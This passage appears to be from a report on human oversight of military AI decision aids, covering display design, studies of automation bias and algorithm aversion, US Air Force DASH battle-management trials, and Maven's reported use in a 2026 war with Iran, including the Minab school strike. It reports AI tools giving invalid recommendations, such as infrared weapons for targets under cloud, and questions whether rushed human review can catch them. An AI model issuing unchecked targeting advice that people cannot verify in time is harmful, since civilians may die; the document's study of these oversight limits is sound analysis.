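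A written explanation can also sound convincing without describing the calculation that produced the answer, especially when the software generates fluent text. Linking each reason to a stored measurement would at least let the operator confirm that the cited facts are true, though not that the software used them.

The explanation should also include evidence against the machine's label. If a display lists only the reasons for "hostile", the operator has nothing to weigh against them. The strongest contrary fact takes up one line and is the most likely to change the operator's mind when the label is wrong.

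### One aircraft in three forms

Suppose track 7022 is 30 miles away and flying towards the ship at 6 miles a minute. It has descended from 14,000 to 12,000 feet in the last minute. It is inside a civil airway, sends a civil transponder code, has no radar emissions and has not answered one radio warning. The same data could appear on the console in any of these forms:

| Form | Text on the console |
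|---|---|
| Evidence | Suggests threat: descending 2,000 feet a minute, closing, no answer to one warning. Suggests harmless: inside airway, civil code, no radar emissions. Unknown: aircraft type, flight plan. Threat assumes: armed, civil code is a disguise. Harmless assumes: descending to land, radio on another frequency. |
| Recommendation | Warn again. Turn ship and watch its course. |
| Conclusion with reasons | Possible threat, low confidence. Descent and silence outweigh airway and code. Within 20 miles in 100 seconds. Flight schedule not checked. Harmless if it answers or levels off. |

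At four words a second, the evidence takes about 11 seconds to read, the conclusion with its reasons 7, and the recommendation 2. The aircraft covers about a mile while the officer reads the evidence. If weighing the evidence takes another 30 seconds, the aircraft will be four miles closer by the time the officer forms a view.

When the operator has more than about two minutes to decide, showing the evidence is the best choice. That leaves time to form an independent view and perhaps to test an assumption, for example by checking the flight schedule. The evidence can also appear before the operator records a judgment, because it does not reveal the machine's conclusion. However, the software has sorted the facts under two headings, which may slightly influence the operator. A plain list of measurements would avoid that but take more effort to interpret.

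With between half a minute and two minutes left, the officer could use the machine's conclusion, the strongest reason for it and the strongest fact against it. For this track, that might be "possible threat: no answer, descending; but inside airway". The officer can read this in two or three seconds and check any of the three facts at a glance.

With less than half a minute left, only the recommendation is likely to help. The software can store the evidence and reasons so that investigators can later reconstruct what it would have displayed. These time limits are estimates based on reading speed, and a navy would have to measure them with its own crews under stress. Graphics would make evidence usable with less time left, since an officer can recognise a descent on the track history faster than by reading about it.

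### When seconds decide

Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even though it will sometimes lead to the wrong action. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious.

The argument for recommendations is that a correct judgment is worthless if it comes too late. Suppose a missile may be approaching, and the software recommends the right action 90% of the time. Officers who follow the recommendation always act in time. Officers who weigh the evidence choose the right action 95% of the time but finish in time in only 80% of cases. They then take the right action in time in 76% of cases:

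0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

Displaying the recommendation is clearly better here. Displaying the evidence is better only if officers finish in time in at least 95% of cases. The baseline experiment by Hutchins and colleagues also supports displaying the recommendation, because most of the serious errors were omissions. A crew that forgets half of the required actions may benefit more from a timely prompt than from a fuller account of the situation.

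In air defence, however, a decision can be urgent and a wrong action disastrous, so Bragg and colleagues' two conditions conflict. Designers can partly resolve this by considering each action separately. A ship that launches decoys or jams a radar because of a false alarm loses some equipment and reveals its position, but one that fires at an airliner kills hundreds of people. The aid can therefore recommend decoys on much weaker evidence than it would need to recommend firing. Crews need such prompts. In the trial sessions that Hutchins and Kowalski analysed, 11 of the 148 errors were failures to use electronic defences of this kind.

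A recommendation can also produce evidence for the operator's own judgment. If the ship changes course, an aircraft that turns to keep heading straight for it is probably interested in the ship, and one that stays on its original course probably is not. Only one of the ten teams tried this. The recommendation "Turn ship and watch its course" takes two seconds to read, has little downside if the aircraft is harmless, and leaves the identification to the officer.

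When the console recommends firing, it can also show the strongest fact against firing in a few words, such as "engage, but inside airway". Reading the extra words takes less than a second, and in that time a missile flying at 10 miles a minute travels less than a sixth of a mile.

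## How far operators rely on machine advice

An officer who reads "engage, but inside airway" may fire, hold fire or look for more evidence, depending partly on how much weight the officer gives the recommendation. Researchers can measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust an aid, or measure reliance by recording what people do with its advice. The two can differ, because people sometimes follow advice from a system they say they distrust.

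### Asking about trust and observing reliance

The most senior military sample comes from an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine randomised descriptions, which varied in nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

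The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a survey in which nearly 100 senior officers gave more than 800 usable ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military. Their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust dropped most, to 0.47, with the highest number of civilian deaths. Nearly 500 officer cadets at civilian universities took the survey a month later. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones.

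These ratings help designers learn what officers look for in a system. But the officers received no machine advice, so the survey cannot show whether they would have followed it. Their trust may not determine whether a system enters service, either. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust.

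*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) measured both trust and performance. Its 247 participants, recruited online, had to send delivery trucks to the most profitable regions on a map. In each of four scenarios, a different software "bot" proposed a plan, which the participant could correct. The bots' plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible result. Participants trusted the perfect bot significantly more than the worst one, so they had noticed the difference. They also produced significantly better plans with the perfect bot than with any of the others.

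Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the bots' faulty plans even when they distrusted them. That may be right, but a perfect bot's plan is also the correct answer, so people would do worse without it even if faulty plans had no influence on them. A group that planned without a bot would have helped distinguish these explanations. The bot's accuracy also explained only 3 to 4% of the variation in performance in the first two scenarios and had no significant effect in the last two.

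Unlike Frame's experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* compared decisions made with and without a recommendation. Its participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions in 60 trials of each kind. Another useful measure is whether people check advice before they accept it. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) counted how often participants pressed a button that displayed the distances each recommendation was based on. Someone who checks the advice and then agrees has relied on it less blindly than someone who agrees at once, even though both give the same answer.

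Measuring calibrated reliance requires separate results for right and wrong advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants chose between Plan A, which the automation recommended, and Plan B. The hit rate, H, is the share of trials with right advice in which they chose Plan A. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of trials with wrong advice in which they also chose Plan A. Two standard measures combine these rates:

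d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means the person leans towards agreeing with the machine, whether or not it is right. Someone can therefore become more sceptical, which raises c, without getting better at spotting errors.

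### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The most direct recent evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did an aircraft identification task for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or younger, who had attended university. The members of the public came from a sample of 9,000 adults who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

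Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback, and then identified ten more:

1. An aircraft appeared for 7 or 10 seconds, with some of its features obscured.
2. The participant gave a first answer.
3. An AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an identity. The text described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.
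4. The participant kept or changed the answer.

Participants received no advice in one trial in nine, on average, and their first answer was then final. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Their main analysis covered AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
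|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in the main analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a statistically significant difference. The two rates for each group have different denominators, and the higher one is the better guide to what happens when the machine is wrong, because it counts only trials with wrong advice. The lower one seems to count trials with right advice too. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four trials out of nine, about 524 trials would be expected, close to the 516 in the analysis. Only about half of those, or 258, had wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%. For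 the public, 143 out of 796 is 18.0%. Both are close to the predictions of the statistical model, which used only wrong-advice trials and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean they rejected 89% of it. More probably, in most of the 229 trials the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. If the cadets were as accurate as in practice (77%), they would have started with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials, leaving only 59 in which they could have rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups and more common than automation bias, but neither conclusion is reliable if the count includes people who agreed with the advice.

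The paper's summary tables show cadets changing their answers in 14% of trials and the public in 23%, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% and does not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures, so that comparison holds, but neither pair is a reliable estimate of how often officers change their minds.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that cadets' trust is better calibrated, perhaps because of their training. The cadets were certainly less susceptible to wrong advice, but several other things could explain this:

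- They were better at the task. The public's 52% in practice is barely above guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to anyone. The model adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, though five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill.
- The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025.
- The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% male, while the matched public came from nine countries and was 43% male.
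- Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the experiment, and those who volunteered may have been more careful than the rest.

Knowledge of and experience with AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to. If the academy made the difference, it may have done so through general training in making decisions under pressure rather than lessons about AI.

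The experiment also can't show whether the cadets would rely enough on a good aid. The researchers randomised whether the AI's advice was correct, so it was right only about half the time. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is worthless and is best ignored. Participants did not know this, but the cadets' reluctance to switch happened to suit an aid this bad. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, the same reluctance would make them miss many correct identifications.

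The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which the machine raises no alert and the operator misses the problem, because every participant had to judge every aircraft. A ship's watch team tracking 30 contacts could easily overlook one, and the cadets' results do not indicate how often that would happen.

### What makes people rely more or less

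*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a collision-avoidance aid for ships, uses a model of how far people depend on an aid's advice. In this model, dependence varies with the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem, how well the user can understand what the aid is doing, and whether it only diagnoses the situation or also recommends an action. The operator's skill, workload and experience also matter.

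#### Difficulty and time pressure

People rely on advice more when they can't work out the answer themselves. Among the 9,000 adults in the nine-country study, the switching rate was 23% overall and about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone. Better evidence that time pressure matters comes from the pathologists described earlier, who moved further towards the AI's answer when hurried.

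Skill, by contrast, reduces reliance on advice. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers in over 25% of trials with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. Relying less on advice as skill increases is sensible as long as people judge their own skill correctly. An officer with a good record on aircraft might be overconfident about small boats and reject advice he or she needs.

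#### Workload

A busy operator has less time to check advice, but also less time to read it. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, participants defended a simulated ship with or without an additional tool for noticing changes on the display. Those with the tool reported a higher workload and let significantly more attackers hit the ship, while their classification of aircraft did not differ significantly. Monitoring the tool took attention from defending the ship, so it could do harm even when it was correct. A crew in this position may reasonably ignore a new aid, and researchers who counted ignored advice would record this as algorithm aversion.

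Advice can also reduce workload. In the second of two route-planning experiments in *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), participants with an aid chose better routes and found the task less demanding. An aid's effect on workload may depend on whether it does part of the job or adds another display to watch.

#### High past accuracy

A record of good advice is the best reason to rely on an aid, but it also makes the aid's errors more dangerous. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

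The time it takes to find an error helps to explain why operators check reliable aids less. Suppose checking one recommendation takes ten seconds. If the aid is right 80% of the time, an operator who checks everything finds an error every 50 seconds on average. If it is right 98% of the time, finding an error takes 500 seconds. Most operators would then stop checking. On a busy watch that might be the right choice, unless they miss an error as serious as an airliner labelled hostile.

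A perfect run is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. An aid that is wrong 3% of the time will still get 50 cases in a row right about 22% of the time, so a crew that has seen 50 correct identifications can't tell how soon the next error is likely to come. If all 50 were airliners in airways, the crew has also learned very little about how the aid handles a damaged aircraft or one with a broken transponder. The US Army's Patriot crews were trained to trust their system and had seen it perform well, but under conditions that differed from the war's.

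In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, a hundred young adults had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and a friendly artillery unit to engage it. They did 50 trials alone, then 50 with advice that was always right, then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time. The researchers told them beforehand that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

| | Correct decisions |
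|---|---|
| No advice | 83% |
| Advice always right | 94% |
| Advice right 80% of the time | 89% |

Even the imperfect aid raised average accuracy, but participants did worse when its advice was wrong than when it was right. If they handled right advice as well as they had in the block with the perfect aid, they were correct in only about 69% of the wrong-advice trials, compared with 83% without any aid. The warning that the aid was imperfect evidently did not fully protect them from its wrong advice.

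The study's main purpose was to compare two groups with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. The group that checked recommendations more often was also more accurate and faster when the advice was wrong. Fifty people in each group is too few to justify choosing operators by their genes. The link between checking and accuracy is more useful, since a navy can train people to check and can make checking quicker.

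#### Stated confidence

People respond to what they hear about an aid before they see it work. According to the text of the West Point paper, cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Matched members of the public barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence.

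Testing is normally a good reason to trust an aid, but in this experiment the tested and untested advisers were equally accurate, so the cadets who trusted the label gained nothing. On a ship, words such as "high confidence" could mislead the crew in the same way if the software displays them as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Such a label is useful only if the navy has checked it on the kinds of contact the crew will meet, for example by confirming that identifications marked 90% are right about nine times in ten.

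Among the 9,000 adults, a description of extensive testing made more difference to people who already had above-average trust in AI. Those with less trust tended to rely on their general opinion of the technology. Publishing an aid's test results may therefore do little to persuade the crew members most sceptical of it.

#### Knowledge and training

Reliance on AI may increase with a little knowledge of it and decrease with more. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted rate of switching to an AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

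However, this curve combines switches to right and wrong advice. The fall among the most knowledgeable people could mean that they spotted more errors, or only that they changed their minds less. Another analysis supports the first explanation for people who had done badly during practice. As their knowledge of AI increased, the share of their switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. But only 25 of some 9,000 people reached the top level of knowledge by answering both knowledge questions fully correctly.

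Asking people how much they know is a poor substitute for testing them. In the route-planning experiment by Frame and colleagues, people who claimed more familiarity with algorithms trusted the bots more (r = 0.25) and produced worse plans (r = −0.34), as did those who said they knew about route planning. A navy choosing people to supervise an aid should therefore test them on its errors instead of asking whether they feel comfortable with it.

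None of these studies randomly assigned people to training, so they can't establish what training achieves. A stronger test would randomly assign half a class of cadets to exercises in which the aid sometimes fails without warning, and later measure how both groups respond to right and wrong advice. It would need to include both kinds because training people on failures could make them reject all advice.

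### Experiments with serving operators

Cadets and online volunteers are easier to recruit than watch officers, and studies of experienced personnel tend to be small. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes one such study, which examined whether pilots could keep trusting the reliable members of a swarm. The researchers varied the types of drone, expecting this to help pilots judge them separately, but the variation had no apparent effect on the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons, one of the researchers, was surprised, but thought the scenario might have given pilots too little reason to tell the drones apart.

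The functions of a combat management system vary in reliability, so a crew should be able to trust the software's correlation of radar readings while doubting its estimate of intent. If one conspicuous mistake about intent makes the crew doubt every function, they lose the benefit of the ones that work. Because the sample was small and the scenario may have been weak, it is still unclear whether experienced operators can make this distinction.

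The 2025 trial with 28 military personnel, described earlier, measured how decision support changed their workload and performance, but not whether they could spot bad advice. The West Point experiment therefore comes closest of these studies to directly measuring automation bias in a military population, although its participants had not yet commanded anyone. Serving officers might do better because they know the equipment, or worse because, after years of correct advice, they see checking as a waste of time.

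### Why the same operators make both errors

Anyone who can't perfectly distinguish right advice from wrong will make the errors of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, although the two sound like opposite traits. People who accept advice more readily will follow more wrong recommendations but discard fewer right ones. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants apparently accepted some wrong advice in the later trials, yet they had also given wrong answers in 6% of the trials in which the advice was always right. Some of these wrong answers may have occurred because time ran out, but participants would have avoided nearly all of them by simply copying the aid.

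Which error appears also depends on whether operators form their own answer before they see the machine's. The cadets answered first, so they ignored the machine if they stuck with their initial answer, whereas the truck planners started from a bot's plan and followed the machine if they stuck with that. A person reluctant to revise could have looked averse to machine advice in the first experiment and biased toward it in the second. Asking operators to commit to an answer first, as a remedy for automation bias, can therefore make them more likely to ignore advice they should follow.

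Operators may also treat different kinds of advice differently. Within the same minute, a tactical action officer might dispute a "hostile" label on an aircraft he or she has been watching for five minutes and accept without question the absence of alerts on 29 other tracks. The first may be algorithm aversion and the second automation bias. A single trust score that averaged the two could make the officer's reliance on the software look moderate and appropriate.

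Under-reliance has its own causes. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people lost trust in a normally reliable system after seeing it fail, and other work in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. In the route-planning experiment, trust declined over the four scenarios regardless of the bots' accuracy. Some caution is reasonable when a wrong answer could kill people, but it is a problem if the operator's judgment is less accurate than the aid's.

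It is also easy to see aversion to machine advice where there was no advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues see it in the Vincennes crew, but, as explained earlier, the ship's combat system never identified the airliner as civilian.

### What the number of overrides can show

Override counts are easy to collect, but they can mislead a navy that takes a fall in overrides as a sign that crews have learned to trust an aid. Suppose three crews use an aid like the one in the earlier example, which classifies 900 of 1,000 tracks correctly. Each track is either hostile or harmless, so every override either corrects an error or creates one.

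| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| Overrides | 150 | 256 | 152 |
| Machine errors that get through | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| Errors the crew adds | 90 | 180 | 72 |
| Total errors | 130 | 204 | 92 |
| d′ (telling right from wrong) | 1.53 | 1.55 | 2.25 |
| c (negative means a lean towards agreeing) | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.28 |

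Crews A and C override almost equally often, but C makes 38 fewer errors because it is better at choosing which advice to override. Crews A and B are almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and differ mainly in how willing they are to agree. B catches more of the machine's errors but adds twice as many of its own.

A crew that never overrode the machine would make 100 errors, fewer than A or B. With an aid this accurate, fewer overrides could therefore reduce the total number of errors. But all 100 of the machine's errors would go uncorrected, including any in which it had labelled an airliner hostile.

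Calibrated reliance also requires operators to override the aid in the right cases, not just as often as it is wrong. If an aid got 100 of 1,000 identifications wrong and a crew overrode 100 at random, the crew would on average catch only 10 of the aid's errors and spoil 90 of its right answers. Together with the 90 errors it missed, that would make 180 errors in all.

Changes in the number of overrides over time are just as ambiguous. If an upgrade made the aid right about 950 tracks instead of 900, Crew A would go from 150 overrides to 125 without changing its behaviour. The number would also fall to 125 if the software stayed the same and the crew began accepting 92% of right advice and 47% of wrong advice. The crew would accept 20 of the machine's errors in the first case and 47 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the navy needs to know which identifications were right, and in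 ordinary operations it may never learn this for most of them.

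## Oversight of fast advisory systems in trials and in war

Evaluators can tell which recommendations were right more easily in a simulated battle than in a real one, because they write the scenario. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has used simulated battles to test AI tools for its air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets. These trials are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from companies, watch battle managers at work, build a tool for part of the job within about two weeks, and test it with them in Las Vegas. The tools propose actions, weapons or plans, and the battle managers choose.

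### The trials of 2025

DASH 1, in April, covered the first step after a battle manager notices an object, which is to work out what the force could do, and was permitted to do, about it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers ran a scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said machine errors were "on par with human error".

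Everyone used the new tools second, so practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, but probably not all of it. If "on par" means the same share of answers was wrong, the extra valid solutions came with about three times as many invalid ones as before, which someone has to catch.

DASH 2, in July, covered choosing a weapon for a target that the crew had already identified. Each tool produced a ranked list of available weapons, according to DefenseScoop. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, and was about as accurate as people. It also reports that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70%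 to more than 90%. This estimate suggests how many recommendations a single omission can make invalid.

Officials have given different figures for the gain in speed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the trials, told reporters that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. By those numbers, the software was about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per option, but it produced only about three times as many options. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. The figures may describe different tools or problems. All indicate a large gain, but none reliably measures its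 size.

Claude also said that some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being recommended for a target under cloud. To catch this, a battle manager has to know both the weather and how the weapon finds its target. In most cases the tools gave reasons for their rankings, but they help less when the error comes from a factor the software left out.

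DASH 3, in September, moved on to full courses of action, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the software produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid.

The comparison put the people at a disadvantage that those numbers don't show. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and put them under time pressure. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material. The company behind the best tool had reorganised all of it for its software, whereas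 the operators had to remember what they had read. The 97% is also for one tool, picked from several after the results were in, while the 48% is for people in general. Ohlund said none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

The trial was also a weak test of the kind of error found in DASH 2. The simulation did not fully model weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool that scored 97% in the trial could still make errors such as recommending an infrared weapon in cloudy weather.

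The most useful result for oversight would be the share of invalid plans that operators rejected when working with the software, but neither the 97% nor the 48% figure measures this.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in one workflow. The first proposed actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built a full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes one captain who said, after a week of practice, that his team could complete five or six taskings with the software in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed and that initial trends showed faster decisions.

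Errors can accumulate when one tool's output feeds the next. Suppose a plan passes through three tools, and an uncorrected error in any of them makes it invalid. If each tool is right 97% of the time, 91% of plans are valid. At 90% accuracy per tool, 73% are valid, and at 70%, 34% are. The Air Force's model divides the production of an executable plan into 13 steps. If all 13 were automated and each was right 97% of the time, 67% of plans would be valid. Operators can stop errors from carrying forward by checking between steps, but each check uses some of the time the software saved.

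A Space Force member led the crew in the next trial, in July 2026, which included scenarios where the rules of engagement changed during the run. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed developers and operators measurements of each run in real time, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Did the operators keep a picture of their own?

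The published accounts of these five trials report no test of this. In DASH 2, Air Force researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. In July 2026 they analysed workload again, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Measuring workload is a poor substitute for such a test, because an operator who has time to think about the battle and one who has stopped following it may both report that the work has become easier.

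The question matters because the trials aim to move mental work to the computer, as Ohlund explained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. A lieutenant in DASH 3, who began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools more, called the software's plans "a solid starting point to build from" and said that some were about 80% solutions. But operators can also come to treat a starting point as the default, as the airline pilots described earlier did.

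In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes two roles for the operator. A human in the loop helps to create the decision, while a human on the loop makes the final decisions after the computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced everything. Other writers usually use "on the loop" for someone supervising a machine that acts unless stopped. Under Ohlund's definition, the person on the loop decides, but may know the situation only through a list the software has already sorted.

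Testing for this would be fairly cheap. Evaluators could pause a 45-minute simulation without warning, blank the screens, and ask each operator what threatens the force, what the current plan is and what would make it fail. They could also remove the software halfway through and see how well the crew carries on, or insert a few plans with known faults and count how many the crew approves.

### The seconds available for each recommendation

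In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. For one person reviewing one company's output, this works out as:

3,600 seconds / 6,000 solutions = 0.6 seconds per solution

3,600 seconds / 20 problems = 180 seconds per problem

Each problem had about 300 solutions. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking all 6,000 solutions would take 50 hours. In the three minutes available for each problem, the reviewer can check six of the 300 or so, or 2%, and the software's ranking determines which six.

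However, a battle manager needs only one good solution to each problem, so the reviewer doesn't have to check all 300. If 70% of solutions are valid and the reviewer starts at the top of the list, the reviewer will find the first valid one after 1.4 checks on average, or 43 seconds. The main danger is that the reviewer approves an invalid solution before reaching a valid one.

The table shows how many of 20 problems end with an invalid solution if reviewers notice 80% of invalid solutions and never reject a valid one.

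| Valid solutions | Reviewer takes the first solution unchecked | Reviewer checks each solution until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Checking removes most of the errors in every row, which supports the view that review can work. But this assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors, and they tend to check less as a tool gets better. If they notice only 20% of the 97% tool's errors, about 0.5 problems out of 20 end badly, slightly more than with careful review of the 90% tool.

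The table also rests on the assumption that errors are scattered at random through the list. If the software does not account for cloud, every infrared option for a target under cloud is wrong, and the top six solutions may all share the fault. A reviewer who has not thought about the weather could approve any of them.

Three minutes is too short for the reviewer to produce a full plan before seeing the software's, since unaided crews needed more than five minutes per option. The reviewer could still spend 15 seconds recording what any acceptable plan must satisfy, such as "cloud over target, no infrared" or "keep two tankers in reserve". The software could then mark the options that break these conditions. This records a small part of the operator's judgment before the operator sees the machine's, and it catches the errors the operator can anticipate. The console could also cap the list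 at five or six options, and the reviewer in this example would lose nothing because there is no time to read the rest.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's AI command-and-control software. American forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, the Pentagon's AI chief stated that the number of users had grown fourfold and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). Stanley is an advocate of the system, but his claims are specific and he made them to Congress. They cover speed and use, but not how often the targets were correct.

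Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also cites press reports that the military used an Anthropic language model through Maven during the war. The advocacy group argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of such software into many more kinds of military work, not autonomous weapons.

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The reported death toll ranges from more than 150 to at least 175, mostly children. Much of the later argument about Maven concerns this strike, and the evidence for the various claims about the strike differs widely.

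| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| US forces hit the school by mistake | Preliminary conclusion of Pentagon investigators, according to the New York Times |
| Outdated data led to the strike | Reported as the likely cause |
| Maven helped coordinate strikes on 1,000 targets that day | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Maven or another AI system selected the school as a target | A question from members of Congress, with no public finding |
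| A person verified the target before the strike | A question from members of Congress, with no public finding |

Common Dreams relays the New York Times report and quotes the letter in which Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether AI had identified the school and whether a human had checked. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, gives the probable cause and cites Bloomberg's reporting. In October, he still described Maven's role as an open question.

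Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This suggests somebody saw a weakness in how the system handled old information, but it does not establish that Maven recommended the school. A human analyst could have put the site on a target list years earlier, and Maven could have only passed the entry along. In that case, the failure would be in record-keeping, and faster software would have given people less time to notice it.

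The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours also does not show how long anyone spent on each one. It averages 86 seconds per target, but staff can prepare fixed targets long before a war starts. Early preparation has its own risk, because a building's use can change between the first check and the strike.

Congress has had trouble getting answers about the military's use of AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* describes members who oversee the military but did not know how AI was being used in the war, although Representative Rob Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

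Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 went further, telling Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is compatible with Wittman's confidence, because a person may approve every strike without having the time or information to judge each one.

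### What the rules require of human judgment

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and training. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require the operator to form a judgment before seeing the machine's.

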